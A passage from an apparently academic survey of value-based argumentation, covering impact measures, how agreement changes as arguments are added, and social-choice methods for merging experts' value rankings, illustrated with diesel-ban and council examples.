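| Gradient (effect of a tiny change in initial strength) | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.5 |

Plain removal counts c's support twice, once as part of b's contribution and once as c's own. The second measure gives the right sum here but not in every graph. Under all five gradual semantics that Kampik and colleagues examine, only Shapley contributions always add up to the total change. Plain removal is the only measure that always equals the change caused by removing the argument.

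No measure could guarantee both, because the effects of separate removals may not add up to the total. The same is true of values, as the impacts of −1/4 in the four-argument example show. Kampik and Nieves's definition measures how agreement would change if the group set one value aside. To divide responsibility for the disagreement across several values, the group needs Shapley shares. The gradient has no counterpart here, because a ranking contains no strengths to change slightly.

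Al Anaissy, Delobelle and colleagues (2024), in *Impact Measures for Gradual Argumentation Semantics*, study graphs that contain only attacks. Their first measure compares an argument's strength with and without a set of other arguments. Their second uses Shapley values to divide an argument's loss of strength among the attacks on it, then multiplies these shares along each path to find the impact of more distant arguments. Under this second measure, the impact of a set is the sum of its members' impacts.

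In one graph from Al Anaissy and colleagues, two arguments have removal impacts of −0.174 and −0.026 on a target, but their joint impact is also −0.174, because the second can reach the target only through the first. The Shapley-based impacts are −0.235 and −0.041, and the joint impact is their sum, −0.276. Al Anaissy and colleagues point out that additivity makes the impact of a set easier to explain but rules out *accrual*, in which several arguments together have more or less force than the sum of their separate effects. The median in the four-argument example shows accrual, because it takes all four values to produce any loss, and this cannot be seen from their equal shares of −1/16.

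In *Set Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation and their Principles*, Naudot, Brännström and colleagues (2025) measure the contribution of a set of arguments directly. In one of their examples, two arguments each have a negative contribution, because removing either one would strengthen the target argument, but their joint contribution is positive, because removing both would weaken it. They also define a Shapley measure that treats a group of arguments, such as all those put forward by the same person, as one player, which reduces the number of combinations to check.

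If the same idea is applied to values, the shares can depend on how the values are grouped. In the four-argument example, a's and b's values have a combined share of −1/8 in the loss of median agreement. If they count as one player while c's and d's values remain separate, there are three players, all necessary for the loss, and the combined share shrinks to −1/12. Whoever builds the model decides whether safety and health are one value or two, and that choice can change their share of a disagreement even if nobody changes their mind.

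Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks*, explain why one argument is stronger than another. In their toy example, an animal has stripes and eats plants, and the model gives "zebra" a strength of 0.875 and both "horse" and "tiger" 0.5. The stripes explain why "zebra" is stronger than "horse", and the diet explains why it is stronger than "tiger". They measure a feature's contribution to such a gap by calculating its contribution to each of the two arguments and subtracting one from the other. They can use the removal, Shapley or gradient measure to calculate these contributions.

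Because the method uses subtraction, a feature's contribution to the gap between zebra and tiger equals the sum of its contributions to the gaps between zebra and horse and between horse and tiger. Value impact on the satisfaction between two parties does not add up this way. In the four-argument example, b's value has an impact of −1/2 between parties 1 and 2 and −1/2 between parties 2 and 3, but 0 between parties 1 and 3. This is reasonable because satisfaction measures how far apart two parties are, not which of them is ahead, and distances need not add up. Yin and colleagues' method is therefore a useful model for explaining why a party prefers one policy to another, but it would need changes to explain why two parties disagree.

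### How large the impact is in random frameworks

Small examples can make the influence of a value look larger than it usually is. Kampik and Nieves therefore measured value impact in randomly generated frameworks with three parties and between 5 and 20 arguments. Each argument had its own value and could attack up to three others, with a 50% chance of each attack. The program gave every party five preferences, each chosen so that it could make an attack fail.

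They ran the test in two settings. In one, each of the first five arguments had a 50% chance of belonging to the topic, so the topic's size did not depend on the size of the framework. In the other, every argument had a 50% chance. They generated 30 frameworks for each framework size, although they also mention averaging over 20. In each framework, they picked one value at random from those whose argument had an attacker, deleted its preferences, and recorded the size of the change in agreement.

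They then expressed the average change as a fraction of the largest change possible from the starting degree. A degree of 0.5, for example, can change by at most 0.5. The average was typically no more than 10% of this maximum and never exceeded 20%, even for minimal agreement. On the same scale, the impact of b's value on minimal agreement in the four-argument example is 50%. The average impact also tended to fall as the frameworks grew, more clearly in one setting than in the other. (The paper describes both settings in the same words at this point, but it seems to mean that the decline was clearer when the topic grew with the framework.)

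An average of 10% could come from a small effect in every framework or a large effect in a few, so these averages do not show that individual values rarely matter. Some of the selected values probably had no effect because no party had ranked them. In a framework with 20 values, a party's five preferences can involve at most ten of them. The experiment also did not distinguish positive from negative impacts, so it does not show how often a value increases agreement rather than reducing it.

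Giving every argument its own value probably matters most. Kampik and Nieves acknowledge that this choice affects the results and call for further experiments, ideally with real data. When arguments share a few values, as Bench-Capon had in mind, deleting one value can change the outcome of many attacks at once. In the tax dispute, which has only two values, deleting either one changes minimal agreement by the largest possible amount. A better test of value impact for disputes like Bench-Capon's would keep the same random graphs, divide the arguments among three or four values, and report positive and negative impacts separately.

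## How agreement changes when new arguments are added

A degree of agreement describes a debate at one moment, and a new argument can change it. This matters to managers who disagree and commit, because they expect their partial agreement to last. In Hal and Carla's case, the danger to Carla ended the two parties' agreement that Hal was justified, and the fact that she had plenty of insulin restored it. In 2021, Kampik and Nieves suggested judging how reliably parties will keep their opinions either by observing how they decide or by analysing the rules they use to decide, which suits software agents. Their 2025 preprint takes the second approach.

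### What an expansion may change

An *expansion* adds arguments and attacks to a value-based framework under three conditions (Kampik and Nieves call it a normal expansion):

- Old arguments keep their values, and the attacks among them stay as they were. Every new attack has a new argument on at least one side.
- The parties stay the same and keep all their preferences. Any new preference must involve a new value.
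- The topic may grow, but only by new arguments.

When new arguments are added, the parties must not change their preferences between old values or discover a conflict between two old arguments. They also can't form new preferences between old values. For example, a party that has never compared life with freedom cannot rank a new value below life and above freedom because, by transitivity, it would then also rank life above freedom.

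Kampik and Nieves give an abstract example that fits the tax dispute if a is "raise taxes" and b is "lower taxes". These two arguments attack each other, and b also attacks c, which could be a plan for spending the extra revenue. Party 1 ranks a's value above b's and accepts {a, c}. Party 2 has the opposite ranking and accepts {b}. If the topic is a and b, the minimal, mean and median degrees of agreement are all 1/2.

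Someone then adds d, which attacks a. For example, d might claim that the increase would break an election promise, with honesty as its value. Party 2 ranks d's value above a's, and party 1 does not rank d's value at all, so d defeats a for both. Once a is rejected, no accepted argument defeats b, so both parties accept {b, d}. All three degrees rise to 1, even if the topic includes d. Party 1 still prefers equality to enterprise, but d defeats its argument from equality on the basis of a different value.

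The result depends on how party 1 ranks the new value. If party 1 ranks equality above honesty, d's attack fails and party 1 accepts {a, c, d}. The parties then disagree about taxes as before, but minimal agreement over a, b and d is 2/3, up from 1/2, because both parties accept d.

### When a conclusion survives

In deductive logic, adding premises never removes a conclusion. This property is called monotony, and non-monotonic logics are named for violating it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic*. A theory of argument has to violate it too, since a good objection should be able to overturn a conclusion. *Change in Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* (2014) defines several versions of monotony for adding an argument, including a basic and a sceptical version, neither of which implies the other. The basic version requires each old extension to be contained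 in at least one new extension. The sceptical version requires the arguments common to all old extensions to be common to all new ones.

Kampik and Nieves rely on a weaker property, *weak cautious monotony*. A semantics has this property if some new extension contains all of an old extension's arguments unless a new argument attacks one of them.

The preferred semantics has this property. Suppose no new argument attacks a member of an old preferred extension E. The expansion adds no attacks among old arguments, so E is still conflict-free. All of E's attackers are old, and E still attacks each of them. E is therefore admissible in the larger framework, and Dung proved that every admissible set is contained in a preferred extension.

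The stage semantics lacks this property. A stage extension is a conflict-free set that, together with the arguments it attacks, covers as much of the framework as possible. *Abstract Argumentation and the Rational Man* (2019), an earlier paper by Kampik and Nieves, gives an example in which c attacks d, d attacks e and e attacks c. Each argument on its own is a stage extension, since it covers itself and its target. If a new argument f is added that attacks d, the set {e, f} covers all four arguments and becomes the only stage extension. Anyone who had settled on c then has to give it up, although f does not attack c.

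Kampik and Nieves show that, in value-based frameworks that use the preferred semantics, all three degrees of agreement stay at 1 if the topic stays the same, every party has an extension that contains the whole topic, and no new argument attacks anything in those extensions. The group can check the last condition on the shared graph, because deleting attacks that fail for a party never creates a new attacker.

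The guarantee is narrow because it also requires that nobody attacks the supporting arguments that lie outside the topic, and people usually add an argument because it attacks something others accept. In Coleman's version of the insulin case, both parties accept A with C's help. Christie's D attacks C, so the guarantee no longer covers A, although A happens to survive.

The guarantee also holds when an expansion gives one party a second preferred extension that rejects the topic. The degree of agreement stays at 1 because the measure uses whichever extension matches best, even though the party could still act on the one that rejects the topic.

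### Why a complete ranking makes verdicts more stable

Under weak cautious monotony, a new argument can overturn a conclusion even if nobody accepts the new argument. Kampik gives an example in the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (Castagna, Mosca and colleagues, 2021). An adviser compares two products, a and b, and finds that a should sell better, so a attacks b and the adviser recommends a. Later the company develops a third product, c. Customers prefer c to a, but b to c. The three arguments now attack one another in a ring, so the only preferred extension is the empty set and the adviser no longer has a product to recommend.

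A stricter principle, *rational monotony*, would prevent this. Under it, an attack by a new argument counts only if some new extension accepts the attacker. *Abstract Argumentation and the Rational Man* finds that, of the semantics it examines, only the naive semantics satisfies the principle. The naive semantics accepts any conflict-free set that can't be enlarged without creating a conflict, whether or not the set defends its members against attack.

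Suppose a party ranks all the values, old and new, and no cycle of attacks consists entirely of arguments with the same value. The party then changes its verdict on old arguments only if it accepts a new argument that defeats an old one it had accepted. The preferred semantics alone does not guarantee this.

The proof uses the fact that such a party's graph of defeats has no cycles, so its single extension defeats every argument outside it. Removing the new arguments that the party rejects does not change what it accepts. If none of the remaining new arguments defeats a member of the old extension, the party still accepts all of that extension's members and still rejects the arguments they defeat, so its verdicts on the old arguments do not change.

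*Abstract Argumentation and the Rational Man* is more pessimistic about value-based frameworks, even when an expansion adds no cycles. But its reasoning uses an acceptance rule under which arguments cannot defend one another, so it does not apply to the preferred semantics.

If every party meets these conditions and the topic is fixed, agreement can change only when somebody accepts a new argument that defeats one of their old conclusions. Until that happens, any argument that all parties reject also stays rejected, which Kampik and Nieves's guarantee does not ensure.

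### How far agreement can fall

Most groups do not accept every argument in their topic. Kampik and Nieves announced on their 2021 poster that they could limit the change in minimal agreement for such groups too, and the 2025 preprint gives a formula. Let T′ be the topic after the expansion, and let k be the number of original topic arguments that all parties accept. If no new argument defeats anything the parties accept, the preprint gives the largest possible fall in minimal agreement as

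1 − (⌊|T′|/2⌋ + k) / |T′|.

This formula cannot be right, because it gives −1/2 when everyone accepts all four arguments of an unchanged topic, and a fall cannot be less than 0. It counts the k arguments twice, once on their own and again as part of the half of the topic that a compromise can always match.

For two parties, the correct limit follows from treating the k arguments separately. Both parties still accept them after the expansion, so they can differ only on the other |T′| − k. A compromise can include all k and match each party on at least half of the rest, rounded down. Minimal agreement therefore falls by at most

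1 − (k + ⌊(|T′| − k)/2⌋) / |T′|.

Two arguments from the road debate show the difference. The first is Privacy, the objection that cameras intrude on people's freedom. While it is the only argument, both parties accept it, so minimal agreement is 1 and k is 1. Someone then adds the proposal Cameras, which Privacy attacks, to the topic. The party that ranks life above freedom accepts both arguments, but the other accepts only Privacy, so minimal agreement falls to 1/2. The corrected formula allows a fall of exactly 1/2, while the preprint's formula allows none.

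The preprint's formula can also fail when the topic stays the same. Suppose nothing attacks a, while x, y and z attack one another in a ring, and x also attacks b. Each argument has its own value and neither party has any preferences. Both parties accept only a, because they cannot accept anything in the ring and so cannot defend b against x. With a and b as the topic, minimal agreement is 1 and k is again 1.

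Adding an argument d that attacks x lowers minimal agreement to 1/2, although d attacks nothing that either party had accepted. One party ranks x's value above d's, so the attack fails and that party still rejects b. For the other party, d defeats x, so b becomes acceptable and the party accepts {a, b, d, y}. Both parties had rejected b only because neither could resolve the ring, and adding d resolves it for the second party.

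The correction also holds for three parties, because the lower bound on minimal agreement also holds for three. The bound fails for groups of more than three parties, so the only general limit on how far minimal agreement can fall in those groups is 1 − k/|T′|.

Kampik and Nieves leave limits for mean and median agreement to future work. Neither measure can drop below 1/2 on the disputed arguments, so both fall by at most (|T′| − k)/(2|T′|), regardless of group size.

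For a topic that contains four arguments after the expansion, the largest possible falls are:

| Accepted by all at the start (k) | Minimal: preprint's formula | Minimal: two or three parties | Minimal: any number of parties | Mean or median: any number of parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/8 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | −1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
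| 4 | −1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All these limits assume that no new argument defeats one the parties already accept. Otherwise, a single new argument can end complete agreement. Christie's argument D did this when the topic was C alone, reducing minimal agreement from 1 to 0.

### Expansions of random frameworks

These limits describe the worst case, so Kampik and Nieves also tested what usually happens. They generated random frameworks with three parties and between one and ten arguments, much as in their test of value impact. They then added between one and fifteen arguments, each with its own value, and gave every party roughly one new preference per new argument. They repeated this 30 times for each number of added arguments and averaged the change in agreement. In one setting the topic stayed fixed, and in the other each new argument had a 50% chance of being added to the topic.

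Median agreement was the most stable of the three degrees, and minimal agreement was the least stable. All three were less stable when the topic grew, and minimal agreement could then change sharply. Adding more arguments did not clearly produce a larger change. Kampik and Nieves suggest that a large expansion may be less likely to change agreement on a fixed topic, but they warn against reading much into the spikes in their averages. They conclude that "disagree and commit" may be workable, because median agreement changed relatively little when the topic was fixed, but that one cannot expect every party to remain satisfied.

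Median agreement is stable partly because, with three parties, it equals the minimal agreement of the two who are closest to each other. The third party could reverse its position completely without changing the median, as long as it did not move closer to one of the others.

Like the test of value impact, the experiment did not distinguish increases in agreement from decreases, so a debate like the tax example, in which agreement rises from 1/2 to 1, counts as very unstable. A group that has already committed to a decision mainly needs to know how often agreement falls, and by how much.

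The random debates differed from real ones in two ways. New arguments could attack old ones but not the reverse, so only another new argument could counter a new one. This probably made the old conclusions easier to overturn. On the other hand, the new arguments attacked random targets, whereas a real opponent would attack whatever the group had just agreed on.

### Committing to earlier conclusions

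Kampik and Nieves propose that members of a group keep their agreement stable by committing to a principle such as weak cautious monotony, even if their own semantics violates it. After each expansion, each member checks whether the principle requires keeping an earlier extension. If it does, the member keeps that extension while departing from their usual semantics as little as possible.

The 2025 preprint illustrates this with three parties that use different semantics and at first all accept a, b and c. Someone then adds two arguments that attack these three but also attack themselves. Without a commitment, minimal agreement falls from 1 to 1/3. If the parties commit to their earlier conclusion, they all continue to accept a, b and c, and agreement stays at 1. This seems reasonable, since an objection that undermines itself is a poor reason to abandon a plan. (Bench-Capon's definition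 excludes such arguments from value-based frameworks.)

A commitment can also protect a party from manipulation. In an example from *Abstract Argumentation and the Rational Man*, a decision-maker accepts b and c, both of which attack a. A consultant then adds d, e and f, presenting them as just further options. These three attack one another in a ring, but d also attacks c, so the decision-maker can no longer defend c, even though none of the new arguments is acceptable either. By comparing the two results, the decision-maker can notice that the additions have reversed an old judgment, and can keep the original decision.

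Kampik's product adviser could keep its earlier recommendation in a more artificial way, by adding an argument whose only purpose is to attack the new product c. Once c is defeated, a defeats b and the adviser recommends a again. But an artificial argument against b would have led it to recommend c instead. The only reason to attack c rather than b is that the adviser had already recommended a. Kampik acknowledges that it would be better to delay the decision and gather more information, where possible.

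A stronger commitment to earlier conclusions restricts a party more when new arguments are added. Kampik and Nieves define a strong principle of commitment, under which a party may abandon an earlier extension only if that extension faces an attacker whose defence ultimately rests on arguments that have no attackers. They use a framework that at first contains only the argument a to show that the preferred semantics violates this principle. Two new arguments, b and c, then attack each other, and both attack a. The preferred extensions are now {b} and {c}, neither of which contains a. But the only defence b or c has is its own counterattack, so a party committed to the strong principle must keep a.

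Suppose a is a plan for an outdoor concert, b is a forecast of storms, and c is a rival forecast of dangerous heat. The party committed to the strong principle would go ahead with the concert even though both forecasts count against it. Bench-Capon's argument about P and not-P has the same form, and the opponent in that argument could not rationally refuse the conclusion that followed from both P and not-P. The commitment lets the party refuse such a conclusion without giving it a good reason to do so.

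Commitments also make the outcome depend on the order in which arguments are raised. A group that heard both forecasts before anyone proposed the concert would not accept the plan, while a group with the same arguments and values that heard them afterwards would keep it.

The effect of new arguments matters most when a group agrees early. *Ill-informed Consensus or Truthful Disagreement?* (Stein, Romeijn and Mäs, 2025) uses an agent-based model to study groups whose members have conflicting interests. It starts from the observation that people with limited information can reach a consensus where complete information would leave them fundamentally divided. In such a group, a falling degree of agreement may mean that members are learning what is at stake for each of them. Committing to earlier conclusions would keep the degree of agreement high by preventing members from acting on what they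 had learned. It is safer for a group to commit after the main objections have come up, and to agree in advance which kinds of new argument would reopen the decision.

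## Combining different value rankings into one decision

A degree of agreement measures how far apart the members of a group are, but it does not determine what they should do. A council that has to approve or reject a proposal needs a procedure for combining its members' value rankings into one verdict, however low their agreement.

The members can combine their views at any of three stages:

- *Rankings*: they merge their value rankings into one group ranking and use it to evaluate the arguments.
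- *Attacks*: each member works out which attacks succeed under their own ranking, and the group merges these graphs of defeats.
- *Conclusions*: each member works out which arguments they accept, and the group votes on those.

*Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (Lisowski, Doutre and Grandi, 2019) compares merging rankings with merging attacks. Merging attacks requires less information from experts, who may be willing to show how they see a debate but not how they rank the values behind it. If the group merges rankings instead, it can always justify the result by pointing to its common ranking.

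### Three experts and a ban on diesel cars

Lisowski and colleagues give the example of a debate about banning diesel cars to reduce air pollution in big cities. The debate has seven arguments and four values: environmental responsibility, social fairness, infrastructure efficiency and economic viability.

- A: Ban diesel cars (environment).
- B: Artisans deserve protection and cannot afford to change their cars (fairness).
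- C: The city can subsidise electric cars for artisans (fairness).
- D: Electric cars need too many new charging stations (infrastructure).
- E: The city can build some charging stations (infrastructure).
- F: The city cannot afford any additional costs (economy).
- G: Health is more important than the economy, so the city should spend whatever it takes (environment).

B and D attack A, C attacks B, and E attacks D. F attacks both C and E, because subsidies and charging stations cost money. F and G attack each other. The three experts on the panel have different rankings, and each has a single preferred extension:

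| Expert | Ranking | Attacks that fail | Accepted arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | economy > infrastructure > fairness > environment | G on F | {B, D, F} |
| 2 | economy > environment > fairness > infrastructure | B on A, D on A, G on F | {A, B, D, F} |
| 3 | fairness > environment > economy > infrastructure | D on A, F on C, F on G | {A, C, E, G} |

Lisowski and colleagues merge the rankings with the Borda rule. Each expert gives a value one point for every value they rank below it. The economy scores 7, fairness 5, the environment 4 and infrastructure 2, so the group ranking is economy > fairness > environment > infrastructure. Under this ranking, no attack on F succeeds, and F defeats C, E and G. Because C is defeated, B survives and defeats A. The panel accepts {B, D, F} and rejects the ban.

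Merging the attacks by majority produces the same graph as the Borda ranking. At least two experts recognise each of the attacks by B on A, C on B, E on D, and F on C, E and G. Only one recognises D's attack on A, and only one recognises G's attack on F.

Two of the three experts, however, accept the ban. If the panel votes on the conclusions, A, B, D and F each get two votes and C, E and G each get one, so the panel adopts Expert 2's position and bans diesel cars. Lisowski and colleagues compare the graphs without working out which arguments are accepted in each, so this conflict does not appear in their paper. The conflict is not specific to the Borda rule, because a majority vote on each pair of values gives the same group ranking.

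### The discursive dilemma

Lisowski and colleagues liken the choice between their two approaches to the discursive dilemma, a problem from the theory of judgment aggregation. A group's majority views on the premises of a question can contradict its majority view on the conclusion. The diesel panel is a clear case. Under the group ranking, the ban fails because B stands and B's attack on A succeeds. The experts vote on these two points as follows:

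| | Does B stand? | Does B's attack on A succeed? | Ban diesel cars? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | yes | yes | no |
| Expert 2 | yes | no | yes |
| Expert 3 | no | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes |

The majority's views are inconsistent, even though each expert's views are consistent. Experts 2 and 3 both want the ban, but Expert 2 thinks that the environment outweighs the artisans' problem, while Expert 3 thinks that subsidies solve it. Merging the rankings or the attacks counts these reasons separately, and neither has a majority.

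Which verdict is better depends on whether the group has to publish reasons for its decision, as a court does. If it doesn't, overruling two of the three experts is hard to defend. If it does, voting on conclusions leaves it with a ban that no shared ranking supports. The panel could cite Expert 2's ranking, which supports all the majority verdicts, but two of the three experts reject its preference for the environment over fairness.

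Merging rankings and merging attacks can also give different decisions. Suppose a council has one empty site and three proposals for it: a hospital (health), a school (education) and a park (environment). Each proposal attacks the other two. Three councillors rank health > education > environment, and two rank education > environment > health. The Borda scores are 7 for education, 6 for health and 2 for the environment, so merging the rankings selects the school. But three of the five councillors count the hospital's attacks on both rivals as successful, so merging the attacks selects the hospital, as does a vote on the conclusions. Education gets the highest Borda score because no councillor ranks it last, whereas two rank health last.

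These conflicts cannot arise when there are only two values, provided that the number of parties is odd and every party ranks both values and has a single extension. The parties then form two camps, and all three procedures produce the position of the larger camp.

### Majorities that no ranking can explain

With three values, a majority vote on attacks can produce a graph that does not correspond to any ranking. Suppose that the council has only three members, with these rankings:

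- Member 1: health > education > environment, and so accepts only the hospital.
- Member 2: education > environment > health, and so accepts only the school.
- Member 3: environment > health > education, and so accepts only the park.

Members 1 and 3 hold that the hospital defeats the school, members 1 and 2 hold that the school defeats the park, and members 2 and 3 hold that the park defeats the hospital. The majority's graph is therefore a cycle of three defeats, and its only preferred extension is the empty set. The council accepts nothing, even though every member wants to build something. No ranking could justify this graph, because it would have to place health above education, education above the environment, and the environment above health.

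A vote on the conclusions also accepts no proposal, since each has one supporter. Merging the rankings gives all three values a Borda score of 3, so the decision depends on the tie-breaking rule. The members' views are perfectly symmetrical, so they provide no fair basis for choosing one proposal over the others.

One-way attacks can lead to the opposite failure, in which the group accepts too much. Suppose a attacks b, b attacks c and c attacks a, and each argument has its own value. A party that ranks a's value first, c's second and b's third recognises only the attack on b, and other rankings likewise leave only the attack on c or only the attack on a. If three parties each recognise a different attack, no attack has a majority, so the group's graph is empty and the group accepts all three arguments, although each party rejects one of them.

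Lisowski and colleagues extend this ring to any number of arguments and parties to prove that no *quota rule* is safe. A quota rule includes an attack in the group's graph if at least a fixed share of the parties, such as two thirds, recognises it. In a ring with enough arguments, too few parties may recognise each attack to meet the quota, even though no single ranking can make all the attacks fail.

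### Two impossibility results

Replacing the quota with a cleverer rule does not help much. Lisowski and colleagues consider rules for merging attacks when all the parties' graphs come from the same value-based framework. They show that, with three or more values, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- *Justifiability*: some ranking of the values would produce the group's graph.
- *Unanimity*: if every party recognises an attack, so does the group.
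- *Independence*: whether the group recognises an attack depends only on which parties recognise that attack.
- *No dictator*: no single party's graph is always the group's graph.

The proof uses three arguments that attack one another, like the proposals for the council's site. In such a debate, a party's graph shows its whole ranking, so a rule for merging the graphs is also a rule for merging the rankings. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that any rule for merging complete rankings of three or more options that satisfies unanimity and independence is a dictatorship.

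The second result concerns rules for merging rankings. These always satisfy justifiability, but Lisowski and colleagues prove that any such rule that satisfies unanimity and has no dictator can give different results for parties whose graphs are identical. This can happen because different rankings can produce the same graph. In the diesel debate, no attack connects a fairness argument with an infrastructure argument, so Expert 2 would recognise the same attacks if she ranked infrastructure above fairness. That change would lower fairness's Borda score from 5 to 4, tying it with the environment. If the tie-breaking rule favours the environment, B's attack on A fails and the panel accepts the ban, even though every expert's graph is unchanged.

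This second problem disappears if there are only two values, or if every pair of values has at least one attack between their arguments. Each graph then fits only one ranking. The exception is when there are two values and no attacks between their arguments, but then the ranking makes no difference.

A group has to give up one of the four conditions, and the drawbacks differ a good deal. If the group gives up unanimity, it may ignore an attack that every member recognises, which is hard to defend. Allowing a dictator makes the other members' rankings pointless. If the group gives up justifiability, it can keep majority voting on attacks, which is simple and treats all members alike, but it may reach a deadlock or a decision that it cannot explain by any ranking of values.

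Independence seems the best condition to drop. The Borda rule violates it, and so does a rule that adopts the graph of the party most representative of the group. Without independence, a party's view on one pair of values can change the outcome for another pair. Small differences between graphs can also change the decision. In the diesel case, Experts 1 and 2 each differ from the majority's graph on one attack, but Expert 1 rejects the ban and Expert 2 accepts it.

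### Recovering rankings from graphs

Lisowski and colleagues propose a third procedure, which starts from the parties' graphs but still guarantees that a ranking can justify the result:

1. Each party submits its graph of successful attacks.
2. A rule that the group has fixed in advance selects, for each graph, one ranking that would produce it.
3. The group merges the selected rankings, for example by the Borda rule.
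4. The merged ranking determines which attacks succeed for the group.

Because the selection is fixed, parties with the same graphs always get the same result. The procedure also satisfies unanimity, independence and equal treatment of the parties if the rule in step 3 does. Arrow's theorem still applies, so with three or more values the procedure must violate at least one of the theorem's conditions.

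Their own example shows how much the result depends on which ranking is selected. It uses the diesel panel and selects the ranking for Expert 2 that places infrastructure above fairness. The environment and fairness tie, the tie-breaking rule puts the environment first, and B's attack on A fails. Lisowski and colleagues stop there, but it follows that the panel now accepts {A, B, D, F}, including the ban. The experts' graphs have not changed, so whoever chose the selection and tie-breaking rules decided the outcome, perhaps without realising it. The procedure makes most sense when the experts refuse to reveal their rankings, since it is better to ask them if they are willing to share them.

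### When a party gains by misreporting its ranking

A party that knows how the group will combine the rankings may get a result it prefers by submitting a false one. Lisowski (2018), in *Preventing Manipulation in Aggregating Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, studies debates in which one argument settles the decision, as A does in the diesel case. A party gains from a false ranking if it leads the group to the party's sincere verdict on this argument and the true ranking would not have.

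Expert 2 is in this position. She accepts the ban, but the panel rejects it if everyone reports honestly. If she instead reports environment > economy > infrastructure > fairness, the scores become 6 for the economy, 5 for the environment, 4 for fairness and 3 for infrastructure. The environment now ranks above fairness and infrastructure, so neither B nor D can defeat A, and the ban passes without a tie-break.

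Even someone who decides alone may want to misreport their value preferences to make a decision look principled. In Lisowski's version of the diesel debate, a mayor owns a factory that makes electric cars and has no preference among the four values. With no preferences, every attack succeeds, the grounded extension is empty, and the mayor cannot justify the ban. The mayor can justify it by claiming to rank the environment above the economy. G then defeats F, which defends C and E, and they defeat both objections to the ban.

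Lisowski shows that the problem is general. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem says that when voters choose among three or more options, any rule that lets every option win and never rewards misreporting must be a dictatorship. Lisowski proves that if a party can gain by misreporting in an election about which value comes first, there is also a debate in which it can gain. The reverse does not hold. For example, a rule could let one party choose the top value and use Borda scores to rank the rest. No party could gain by misreporting in an election under this rule, because only the top value matters. But the outcome of a debate can depend on the order of the lower values, which other parties can manipulate. Asking for graphs instead of rankings doesn't solve the problem, because parties can submit false graphs.

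The thesis offers two defences. The first is to use a rule that is hard to manipulate, such as the single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the value that the fewest parties rank first. Finding a false ranking that works under this rule is NP-hard, and Lisowski proves that the difficulty carries over to debates. NP-hardness gives little protection in practice, because the difficulty grows with the number of values. A debate with four values has only 24 complete rankings, so a party that knows the others' rankings can try them all.

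The second defence is to look at the structure of the debate. Lisowski calls an argument *guarded* if a suitable chain of arguments that share its value defeats it under every ranking. Nobody can gain by misreporting in a debate about a guarded argument, since no ranking would lead the group to accept it. The same is true of an objectively acceptable argument, which no ranking would lead the group to reject. This defence therefore works only when the group has no disagreement to resolve.

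A simple majority vote on the ban itself would remove the incentive, because an expert who wants the ban can do no better than vote for it. Voting on conclusions has this advantage when there is one yes-or-no decision, but the group loses a common justification.

### From ranks to weights

A separate line of research combines descriptions of people's values that are richer than a ranking. *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that can favour either the majority or the party furthest from the consensus. *Aggregating value systems for decision support* (Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues, 2024) developed the method further and tested it on two sets of survey data. A person's value system consists of how they rank or weight the values and a table of how each available option bears on each value. The method combines these two parts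 separately and contains no arguments or attacks.

Let Rᵢ(j) be the position or weight that person i gives to value j, R(j) the group's figure for the same value, and wᵢ the influence of person i. The method chooses R to minimise

U = [ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ |Rᵢ(j) − R(j)|ᵖ ]^(1/p).

The number p (at least 1) controls how heavily large distances count. Suppose five people with equal influence put safety in positions 1, 1, 1, 2 and 5 of their rankings. With p = 1, the method minimises the total distance, and the group's position for safety is the median, 1. With p = 2, the position is the mean, 2. As p goes to infinity, only the largest distance counts, and the position is 3, halfway between the two extremes. Lera-Leri and colleagues call p = 1 the utilitarian principle and p = ∞ the egalitarian one. The egalitarian result, like minimal agreement, depends on the worst-off person, not on how many people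 hold each view.

Their first test used the value systems of 795 people who took part in a consultation on energy policy in Súdwest-Fryslân, a Dutch municipality. The five values were cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation and self-determination. The group's positions for them, with 1 as the highest, were:

| p | Cost-effectiveness | Nature and landscape | Each of the other three |
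|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2.14 | 2.53 | 2.90 to 2.91 |
| 10 | 2.74 | 2.89 | 2.99 to 3.00 |
| ∞ | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

The egalitarian result is a tie among all five values, as one would expect in a large group, where somebody ranks each value first and somebody else ranks it last. Moving from p = 1 to p = ∞ cut the largest distance between any person's position for a value and the group's from 3 to 2, and raised the average distance by only 8%, but a ranking in which every value ties cannot guide any decision.

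In each participant's table of values and options, an entry was 1 if the value was relevant to the option and 0 if not. No entry got a 1 from more than half of the participants, so with p = 1 every entry in the group's table was 0. With p = ∞ every entry was 0.5. Only the intermediate settings of p preserved any information. With p = 2, for example, the table showed that 45.2% of participants connected leadership with the option of having the municipality take the lead.

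The second test covered 34 countries in the European Values Study and compared religiosity with permissiveness. When each country's influence was proportional to its population, religiosity had a weight of 0.444 with p = 1 and 0.495 with p = 2, so permissiveness came first. With p = 3, the weight rose to 0.521 and religiosity came first. With p = ∞, population made no difference, and the weight was 0.580, midway between the Czech Republic's 0.22 and Georgia's 0.94.

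So the choice of p can reverse the group's order of values, and people who disagree about religion may well disagree about p. Lera-Leri and colleagues advise decision-makers to plot how the consensus changes with p before choosing a setting. The plot shows how sensitive the result is to p, but it also lets the decision-maker pick the setting that gives the result they want. A group could avoid this by agreeing on p before it sees any figures. For future work, Lera-Leri and colleagues suggest letting each person choose a principle.

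In a more recent application, *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) represents each stakeholder's preferences as a vector of weights, scales the vectors to the same length, and averages them. If a stakeholder's satisfaction with an outcome is the weighted sum of its features, the outcome that scores best on the average weights also has the highest average satisfaction. Unlike a value ranking, a weighted sum lets several lesser considerations together outweigh a greater one, which someone who ranks life above everything else may reject.

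### Changing rankings as little as possible

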